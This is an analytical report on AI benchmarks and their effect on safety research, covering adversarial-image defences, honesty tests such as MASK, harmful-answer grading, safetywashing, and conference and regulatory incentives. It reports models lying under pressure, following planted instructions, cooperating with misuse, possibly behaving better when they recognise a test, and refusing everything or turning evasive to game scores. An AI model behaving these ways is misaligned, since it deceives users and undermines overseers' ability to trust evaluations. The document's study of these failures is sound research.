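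Branford and Kraft also consider the objection that some research is inherently expensive. They reply that the expense looks unavoidable only because benchmarks define progress in a way that requires huge models. This reply is the weaker part of their case, because companies would still have reason to build large models without leaderboards, since people would pay to use them for translation, programming and many other tasks. Branford and Kraft offer a philosophical argument with examples, and they don't estimate how much less concentrated money would be without benchmarks.

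Open entry helps a small team most when an attempt is cheap. The Toronto network ran on ordinary graphics chips, and a Netflix contestant needed little more than a computer and the free data. If a competitive entry requires a $100 million training run, a small team may be allowed to enter but have no chance of winning. It can do better where the rules limit computing power or where the task is too narrow to interest the largest companies, as the leaflet test might be.

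## What happened when safety properties were turned into benchmarks?

Researchers have also built benchmarks for safety properties such as honesty, resistance to attack and refusal of dangerous requests. A company can make a model more capable without improving any of these, so capability scores don't measure them. The researchers hoped that competition would improve these properties as it had improved image recognition. Three attempts have gone far enough to judge: tests with altered images, tests of truthfulness, and an industry test for harmful answers.

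### Pictures altered to fool a program

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading image-recognition program labels correctly, with 88% confidence. After an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, the program labels the picture guacamole, with 99% confidence. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. This particular mistake would do little harm, but the same weakness could matter wherever somebody wants a program to make a mistake.

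Researchers have to agree on what the attacker may do before they can test a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, the inventor of a defence could dismiss every successful attack as unfair, and a critic could claim to have broken any defence by replacing the input image with an entirely different one.

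Under the most common threat model, the attacker knows everything about the program and may change every pixel, but may move each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In symbols, a program $f$ withstands attacks on a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ if

$$f(x+\delta)=y \quad\text{for every change } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this holds. Nobody can check every possible change for a large network, so researchers run attacks and count the pictures it still labels correctly. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 300 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a better attack makes it mislabel another 200, the figure falls to 40%. A published score can therefore only fall as attacks improve, and researchers who test their own defence with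 a weak attack will report a high score.

Many did so without realising it. The usual attack measures how a small change to each pixel affects the program's error, then changes the pixels in whichever direction increases it. Some defences make this measurement unreliable but leave the weakness in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on this effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated thirteen more from leading conferences, although their inventors had tried to design attacks against them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total at more than 50 defences from top venues.

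Some failures had embarrassingly simple causes. Carlini tested a defence published at a top computer security conference using the paper's own attack, and the program's accuracy went up instead of down. Changing one character in the code reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

Unsurprisingly, peer reviewers let these defences through. Carlini says that testing one takes two days, and reviewers have a few hours. Other researchers also have little reason to check afterwards, because it is hard to publish evidence that somebody else's score is wrong. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the field usually doesn't treat breaking a single defence as a research contribution.

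### A leaderboard with a standard attack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tried to solve this by no longer letting inventors choose the attacks used to test their defences. The organisers of its leaderboard run AutoAttack on each submitted model. AutoAttack is a fixed series of four attacks, each tried only on the pictures where the previous ones failed. The organisers exclude three kinds of defence that tend to block standard attacks without making a model more robust, such as those that make random choices.

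AutoAttack, the standard attack, showed that some reported results were greatly exaggerated. One paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a slightly modified attack. AutoAttack now issues a warning when its results show the pattern that revealed the problem in this case.

Researchers and funders both responded. By 2021 the RobustBench leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations, mostly of models from papers at leading conferences, and later papers cited it for the state of the art. Croce and colleagues acknowledge support from Germany's research ministry, the US National Science Foundation, and research offices of the US Army and Navy. They counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's list had reached 13,697 papers when it stopped in September 2025. The university has continued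 the list with an automatic classifier, which had found another 2,806 by September 2026. Many of these papers are about attacks or data other than images, and the subject was already popular before RobustBench, so the leaderboard doesn't explain all the growth.

The results are more modest. In 2021, the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, was 66.6%. Bunzel (2026) examined 98 defended models from the same leaderboard in *VanillaBench*. The newest dated from 2024, and the best reached 75.3%.

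Carlini calls this a plateau after more than nine thousand papers. That is somewhat harsh, because 100% is not a realistic target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from a small study, that people would label only about 90% of attacked pictures correctly. Some attacks change a picture so much that its old label no longer fits, such as a "horse" that no longer looks like one. If 90% is the limit, programs narrowed the gap from 23 points to 15 in about three years. But the paper also estimates that closing the remaining gap with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 advanced chips.

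Defended models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The most robust model in Bunzel's study gets 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, while the best undefended model gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. On average, the defended models scored 7.6 percentage points lower than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

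The gains are also narrow. The best entries use adversarial training, which generates altered pictures during training and teaches the program to label them correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method has held up against tailored attacks but doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. A program that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when somebody rotates the picture. Real attackers also rarely have to keep every pixel within 8 units of the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had asked researchers who claimed a security purpose to give at least one realistic situation in which their rules would apply.

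RobustBench did much more to improve how robustness is measured than to make models robust. It made exaggerated claims easier to catch, and models improved under its rules. But *Auto-ART* (2026) still lists reliance on one kind of perturbation limit among the reasons defences keep failing, and a leaderboard with one main threat model does little to discourage that reliance.

### From truthfulness to honesty

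*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law and politics. A typical question might be whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. People answered truthfully 94% of the time, and the best model 58%. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which made sense because the models had learned to imitate text from the web, and the larger ones were better at imitating it, including its misconceptions.

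TruthfulQA therefore looked like a good safety benchmark, since making a model larger seemed to lower its score. But *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trend later reversed, with still larger models scoring better, and that developers often treated scores on such tests as evidence of honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models gave "accurate and factual information".

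Accuracy and honesty are different. Suppose it is dangerous to drink alcohol with a certain medicine. A model that says the combination is safe because it believes so is inaccurate but honest, whereas a model that knows about the danger but writes an advertisement calling the combination safe is lying. TruthfulQA consists of direct questions that give the model no reason to lie, so it can detect inaccuracy but is likely to miss dishonesty.

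MASK tests for lies in three steps:

1. The tester gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. The tester asks the same model about the same fact three times, without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the answers are consistent. A consistent answer counts as the model's belief.
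3. A second model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they contradict each other, the answer counts as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models whose full results they plotted was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest under pressure (−60%).

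People who labelled 150 of the cases by hand agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. That is good enough to distinguish 63% from 27%, but not 44.5% from GPT-4.5's 43.5%. A more serious problem is that an evasive answer doesn't count as a lie. A model that never gave a definite answer under pressure would get a perfect honesty score, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it more evasive.

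Researchers soon began to use MASK. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) used it to test a method that adjusts models' internal activity to make them more honest. Scale Labs runs a public MASK leaderboard based on 500 private questions and treats models as tied when their scores are too close to separate. Its parent company, Scale AI, helped create MASK.

Musk's company xAI went further and made a MASK score a condition for releasing models. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concentrates on malicious use and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes its release criterion as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This was an easy target, since eight of the ten models for which Ren and colleagues had listed lie rates five months earlier already met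 it.

xAI then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The post objects that the criterion had no exception for coding models. So within six months, a new safety benchmark had influenced a large developer's written policy, but it did not stop a release when a model failed.

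There is less evidence about reviewers and funders. A researcher who proposes a method for making models more honest can now report results on an obvious benchmark, MASK, but that doesn't show that reviewers demand them. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built MASK, so its existence doesn't show that it attracted new funding.

### Grading products for harmful answers

MASK and RobustBench came from small groups of researchers. AILuminate is an attempt by MLCommons, a consortium best known for testing the speed of AI chips, to create an industry standard. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers to requests about subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and private information.

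MLCommons released a trial version of its safety benchmark in 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the benchmark's designers found several ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0 and identified many more problems over the following months.

AILuminate gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The middle grades depend on how the system compares with a reference made from freely available models. If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 3% of requests, a system with 2% would be Good because its rate is close to the reference's, and a system with 1% would be Very Good because its rate is less than half the reference's. An Excellent grade requires fewer than 1 unacceptable answer in 1,000.

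Broad grades discourage developers from competing over differences that could be due to chance, but they also hide real differences. With the same reference, systems with failure rates of 1.4% and 0.2% would both be graded Very Good, although one fails seven times as often. A developer at 1.4% would not get a better grade for reducing its rate to 0.2%.

Harmful answers are also harder to count than wrong labels on pictures. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition, so testers usually use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it contains nothing dangerous. A company could filter its chatbot's answers with a program similar to the judge and get a nearly perfect score without stopping the harmful answers that the judge misses. A chatbot that refuses every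 request would also get a perfect safety score, even though it would be useless.

Rando and colleagues therefore argue that safety research on language models is repeating the history of research on altered pictures, but with a less well-defined problem. They also give the opposing view, that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Both views can be true, since more realistic problems are usually harder to score reliably.

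*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists contributors from many companies and other organizations, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google DeepMind and the European Commission's AI Office. Some of the companies make the kind of product that the benchmark grades, so they had both relevant expertise and a reason to prefer an easy test. Their participation shows that they wanted a say in a common standard, but it isn't evidence that a grade has led any of them to change a product, or that customers and investors pay attention to the grades. xAI's April 2026 safety report, for example, omits AILuminate and uses a private collection of harmful requests instead. Academic reviewers have little to do with a benchmark for finished products, so its influence depends mostly on buyers and regulators.

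### Are safety scores just ability scores?

Larger models failed TruthfulQA at first but later passed it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how many other safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. A company can build a larger model and present its higher score on such a benchmark as an improvement in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

The method has four steps:

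1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary ability tests. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 tests, of skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
2. Standardise each test by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation, so that tests with different scales count equally.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of the tests along which the models differ most. This gives one ability score for each model. It captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.
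4. Rank the models by ability and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

Suppose the pharmacists give five models tests of reading and mathematics, along with two safety tests. The first safety test measures whether a model knows which medicines are dangerous together, and the second measures how often it refuses to leave a warning out of an advertisement.

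| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Ability score | Dangerous combinations | Refuses to hide a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | −1.9 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 20 | −1.1 | 52 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 0.0 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 0.8 | 78 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.2 | 88 | 55 |

With only two ability tests that rise together, the first component gives them equal weight. Model E is 1.41 standard deviations above average in reading and 1.63 in mathematics. Its ability score is the sum of these divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or 2.2. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models, the correlation is

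$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For dangerous combinations, only A and B swap places, so $\sum d^2=2$ and the correlation is 90%. For hiding a warning, $\sum d^2=26$ and the correlation is −30%. A company that trained a larger model could expect a better score on the first test without doing any safety work, but not on the second.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. These are some of the results for chat models, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer:

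| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Knowledge of ethical rules | ETHICS | 82% |
| Harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
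| Hard questions for research on supervising AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Resisting misleading wording | ANLI | 82% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' ability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about good behaviour tended to rise with ability, while scores on some tests of how it behaves did not.

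The choice of metric can matter as much as the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common metric, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. But their Brier scores are $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ and $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, where lower is better, so the second model scores better because it is more accurate.

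Developers have used some of these tests in misleading ways. Scores on one half of a bias benchmark called BBQ have a 77% correlation with ability. BBQ's designers included that half to check ordinary question answering, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. Ren and colleagues also suggest that researchers describe work on ability as safety work to attract grants, and that people assume anything from a safety team is about safety. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't measure how often either happens.

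### What a high correlation doesn't show

A property can matter even if it improves with ability. Patients need a system that can identify dangerous combinations of medicines, and a hospital should prefer model E to model A based on that test, even though scores on it have a 90% correlation with ability. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the property will become good enough in time. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark may measure something valuable, but they argue that safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that making models larger won't solve. That is sensible advice about where to do research, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether a system is safe to use.

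Ability and safety could also be highly correlated without either causing the other, if the companies that can afford the most computing power also do the most safety training. This is probably not the main explanation for TruthfulQA, because the correlation was still 70% among base models, which haven't yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

A low correlation isn't proof of quality either, since a benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. The estimates are also fairly rough. With 26 models, a correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from about 0% to 70%, while one of 80% has an interval from about 60% to 90%. This is enough to show a difference between ETHICS and jailbreaks, but not to draw an exact line between "low" and "high". *Safetywashing* also concludes that theoretical work on AI alignment is a counterproductive guide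 to research. The correlations can't establish that, because they describe existing tests and models, while much of that theory concerns systems that didn't exist in 2024.

The closest follow-up is MASK itself. Its correlation of −60% between honesty and computing power, on a partly newer set of models, supports the finding that behaviour under pressure doesn't automatically improve with scale. But MASK comes from much the same team as *Safetywashing* and tests only one property.

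Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −42% between ordinary accuracy and resistance to small pixel changes, across 63 image models trained against attacks. Bunzel's 2026 data allow a rough check of this result, and in them the most robust models tended to be more accurate. The ten most robust ImageNet models got 77.9% of ordinary pictures right on average, compared with 73.1% for all 30. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 93.7% and 87.5%. One possible reason for the difference is that Ren's set included models trained against weaker attacks, which would keep more of their ordinary accuracy but resist less. A benchmark's correlation with ability depends on which models are in the sample, and it can change as developers adopt new methods.

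### What xAI published in 2026

Companies usually publish safety results in a report called a model card or system card. xAI was late to publish one for Grok 4. In *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) calls these reports an industry standard that the company had skipped. xAI's later cards contain many safety results, but the results are hard to compare.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes these failure rates for the standard version of the model:

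| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests in chat (xAI's own test) | 0% |
| The same, with a jailbreak added by the user | 1% |
| Carrying out malicious tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | 30% |
| Following instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | 33% |
| Lying under pressure (modified MASK) | 27% |

The company's own chat test is saturated, so it can't show whether the next model is safer. The two public tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, leave a lot of room for improvement. The first two rows alone would give a much more reassuring picture.

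The MASK result had improved from 43% for Grok 4. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may be more honest because it follows instructions better. This is puzzling because in many MASK cases the model is told or encouraged to say something false. The same card reports that better instruction-following made Grok 4.20 more likely to cooperate with misuse when an operator's instructions encouraged it, with the rate rising from 16% to 32%.

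The 27% can't be compared with the 26.6% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in the original MASK paper, because xAI modified the test. Most of the card's safety tables compare Grok only with its earlier versions, which may show whether xAI is improving but not whether its model is safer than a competitor's.

By August the test had changed again. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists results on "MASK-Rectified", along with tests of jailbreaks, child safety, self-harm, weapons and sycophancy. Five days after the card's original date, xAI corrected several results, including those for MASK and self-harm. Making the corrections public was good practice, but anyone who had already copied the original figures had the wrong ones.

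The same card makes ability much easier to compare. It ranks Grok against named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others on tests of coding and office work, many of them run by outside organisations. Its stated primary purpose is to describe what the model can do, and it has about twice as many pages on ability as on safety. We would expect this if customers choose models mainly for their abilities.

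Regulation gives developers another reason to test for safety. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the safety chapter of a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and covers risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Even with a shared list of risks, companies' scores are comparable only if they run the same tests in the same way.

### When a model recognises the test

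All these results apply to normal use only if models behave the same way there as they do in tests. A language model may behave better when it recognises a test. Its training data contains a great deal about AI, including descriptions of safety tests. An artificial scenario can also reveal that it is a test, so MASK avoids names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe".

Training may make the problem worse. xAI penalises bad behaviour during training, partly in situations built to provoke it. A model could learn to be honest in general, or only to be careful in situations that look like the ones it was trained on. Either lesson would produce the same good score on a test that resembles those situations.

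In its April audit, xAI found that Grok 4.20 said it might be in a test 9% of the time. The company notes that the model may also recognise tests without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 test scenarios, or 2%. If it recognised 90 of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those, it misbehaved in 20 of the other 910, or 2.2%. But if it silently recognised 800, it misbehaved in 20 of the other 200, and its rate in normal use could be 10%.

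The 9% figure is therefore little help in judging how far to trust the other scores. It doesn't show how often the model recognised a test without saying so, or whether recognising one changed its behaviour. This problem hardly arises with altered pictures, because an image classifier can't recognise that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of honesty and sabotage, which are meant to measure what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

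## How could peer review, competition and funding be made to reward safety?

*Race to the Top*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that AI safety had few benchmarks while most of machine learning had plenty, and argued that building safety benchmarks should be a high priority. They are no longer scarce, and *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. But a safety benchmark changes little unless reviewers ask for it, companies compete on it or somebody pays for good results.

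### Choosing a metric worth competing on

Dan Hendrycks helped to create the MMLU exam and now directs the non-profit that helped to build MASK. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Hendrycks drafted with Thomas Woodside in 2022, treats adoption as the hard part. One bad feature can sink a benchmark, however important its subject. Their main criteria are these:

- It has at least a few thousand test items, so that it can detect a one-point improvement.
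- It gives one overall number, with a known floor and ceiling.
- Current systems score low on it, and at least one new method already beats a simple baseline.
- Researchers can run it easily, without paying people to judge the answers.
- Its items vary in many ways, with different writers or kinds of attack, which makes it harder to game.

This is good advice for getting a benchmark used, but some of it works badly for safety. A single number doesn't show which failures a system still makes. Hendrycks and Woodside also advise against updating a benchmark often, so that scores stay comparable over time. But researchers exposed weak defences against altered pictures by improving the attacks. A ban on human judges makes it hard to test for harms such as manipulation, which programs may not detect.

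Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add a criterion specific to safety: nobody should get credit for raising a safety score just by raising general ability. Suppose a team tries two ways of making a leaflet program refuse more often to leave a warning out of an advertisement:

| Version | Reading | Refuses to hide a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 60 |
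| Same model, new safety training | 80 | 72 |
| Larger model, no safety training | 90 | 72 |

The two new versions would tie on a safety leaderboard. But in the 28% of cases where the larger model hides the warning, it probably writes a more convincing advertisement, so it isn't clear that patients are better off. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the ten-point rise in reading a "capabilities externality", a side effect on general ability. They ask researchers to measure ability alongside safety and show that the balance between the two has improved. The most cautious researchers should look for methods that leave ability roughly unchanged.

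One example is anomaly detection, in which a program flags inputs that are unlike its training data. More accurate image networks tend to be better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection without improving accuracy. The safetywashing analysis later applied this distinction to dozens of models.

The criterion can undervalue work that reduces harm. Training a chatbot on people's preferences can make it both less harmful and more useful, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would give this little credit as safety work because people prefer smarter models. They accept that ability sometimes makes systems safer, but point out that improving it already attracts plenty of effort. For that reason, I think their criterion is a sensible rule for awarding grants. A team could still get round it by reporting an ability test that its method happens not to affect, so whoever runs the benchmark should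 choose the ability tests in advance.

### What conferences have tried

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to discuss how the work might benefit and harm society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers opted out, which the organisers had allowed for very theoretical work. Among theory papers, 25% opted out. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words.

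Some authors took their statements seriously, but they had little to gain from doing so. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and a frank account of possible harms might have put them off. On average, the statements contained more synonyms of "positive" than of "negative" (4.6 against 3.6). After one year, NeurIPS dropped the separate section and added questions about harms to a checklist.

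A second measure from 2020 was stronger because it could affect whether a paper was accepted. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 13 papers reached this stage. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

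The NeurIPS checklist requires less. According to the copy in *FormCoach* (2025), NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that lacks a checklist, but answering "No" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, honestly answers "No" to the question about impacts, as the rules allow. It explains that it discussed benefits to society and "did not address any negative societal impacts".

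NeurIPS has a reason for this leniency. Its 2026 advice tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harms. If a "No" could get a paper rejected, more authors would write "Yes" and add a vague sentence. But when no answer on the form can count against them, authors have little reason to change their research. ICML's 2026 rules at least remove one disincentive to writing an impact statement, by not counting it towards the eight-page limit.

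### Do ethics flags change the research?

The best evidence on box-ticking comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. At the ICLR conference, a reviewer can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Nishi and colleagues looked for flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, found 446 that reappeared in public later, and compared the two versions:

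| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the methods or procedures that the reviewer had objected to. In the rest, they made changes such as removing people's identities from the data, adding a safety test or getting approval from an ethics board. The researchers also found, from the full review histories of 25 papers, that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. One researcher interviewed for the study described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

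The 83% isn't the share of valid concerns that authors ignored, because some flags were probably mistaken, and in six of the 25 histories the authors had been following the relevant practice all along. The sample also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and about 640 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Reviewers had the most leverage over those papers, and the NeurIPS cases from 2020 suggest that authors may change more when acceptance depends on it.

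Nishi and colleagues propose that authors tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and how they responded, because its reviewers may otherwise know nothing about the problem. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the concern without seeing the old reviews. Nishi and colleagues also suggest an ethics review before the main submission, while researchers can still change how they collect data.

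### Asking for safety results

Reviewers could also ask for safety scores, as they ask for accuracy. For example, a reviewer might ask the student with the phone program for a result on the dangerous-combinations test. That request is fair if the paper claims that patients can rely on the program. If the paper is only about shrinking a model to fit on a phone, the test is the kind of extra experiment that the ACL guidelines discourage. If every paper had to report a safety score, authors would soon be filling in a standard table with whichever test is easiest to pass.

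It would be better to tie the request to what a paper claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for papers arguing that a leading model is safe enough to release or that its safeguards are adequate. To check a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, readers need the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Developers often withhold these.

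Some of this material is dangerous to publish, so the proposal has three levels of disclosure. Authors publish everything by default. If publication would create a serious risk, they show the material to a confidential panel and publish a summary. If even the panel can't see it, they may mention the result as background but not use it to argue that the model is safe enough.

Authors who treat the requirements as a formality gain nothing under this system, because weaker evidence means a weaker claim. The main difficulty is that companies make many of their safety claims in their own reports, which a conference can't control. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that those reports cite NeurIPS research and that regulators draw on it. This gives the conference some influence, though companies can still avoid its rules by publishing on their own websites.

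### Weights and minimums

Leaderboard operators have a more direct lever, because they decide how to combine the scores. Suppose the pharmacists give ability a weight of 0.9 and safety a weight of 0.1:

| Model | Ability | Safety | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 60 | 87 |
| G | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Model F wins, although it is far less safe. G would come first only if safety had a weight of more than one-sixth. Alternatively, the pharmacists could refuse to list any model with a safety score below 80, which would exclude F however capable it is.

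The difference also affects what developers do. In their model of leaderboards as a contest, Raman and colleagues point out that the evaluator chooses the weights, and that a larger weight on an ability makes it more worth improving. A small weight may have no effect at all, however. Take the earlier example of two equally good developers who each pay 1/18 per unit of investment, and let the two abilities be general ability and safety. Each developer invests $x$ units in an ability of weight $w$, up to the point where the gain from a little more equals the cost:

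$$w\times\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{1+x}=\frac{1}{18},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=4.5w-1$$

With equal weights, each invests 1.25 units in both, as before. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each invests 3.05 units in general ability. For safety the formula gives −0.55, which means that neither developer spends anything. The weight on safety has to exceed 22% before the first bit of safety work pays for itself. (The threshold depends on the costs in the example, so it isn't a recommendation.)

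If the pharmacists keep those weights but add a safety minimum that takes one unit of investment to reach, both developers will meet it, because doing so costs each of them 1/18 and missing it means losing a place on a leaderboard where each wins half the comparisons. But neither will invest more than that one unit, because above the minimum they face the same weak incentive as before. A minimum score of 80, for example, gives a developer little reason to reach 95, so the pharmacists would have to keep raising the minimum or combine it with a larger weight on safety.

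A minimum score also makes small measurement errors matter. On a 1,000-question test with a minimum of 80%, a model that would get 79% right in the long run has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If its developer may try five times with fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once is about 73%. An operator would therefore need to limit the number of attempts or require a score some margin above 80%.

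The closest thing to a real trial of a minimum standard is xAI's MASK rule, and xAI still released a model that failed it. A company can waive a minimum it sets for itself, so a minimum is more credible if someone else enforces it.

### Prizes and grants

SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety and funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. In 2025 it gave eight of them prizes of $20,000 or $50,000 each. One winner was AgentDojo, the test of planted instructions that xAI included in its April 2026 safety card. The prize probably isn't why xAI included it, because AgentDojo had come out in 2024 and was already well known.

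SafeBench paid people to build safety benchmarks, but 210 now exist, and tests are no longer what the field lacks most. A safety prize could instead pay for better scores, as Netflix's prize did. It would go to whoever most reduced, for example, the rate at which a given model lies under pressure. The sponsor would need hidden test cases and checks that the model hadn't simply become evasive or lost general ability.

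Grants can change research earlier than peer review can, because researchers receive them before choosing their methods. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary tasks, a rule close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's criterion. But the rule applies only to what researchers propose, so a funder that wants to know whether it worked would have to measure safety and ability again when the project ends.

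### Buyers and governments

A large customer can demand tests without passing a law. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them, and to stop using any that don't meet the office's minimum practices. High-impact systems are those whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people. These practices govern what agencies do and set no score that a model must reach. Suppliers therefore have reason to help with an agency's tests, but not to compete with each other on a shared test.

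The European Union's AI Act goes further for the largest models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it using "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art (quoted in Vishwarupe et al.), and the evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave. These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

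The Act doesn't specify the protocols. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds some detail. Under the code, each developer should decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model against that standard and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. This is stronger than xAI's original rule, which only xAI could enforce, because a regulator looks at the standard each developer sets. But two companies can still use different tests and different limits.

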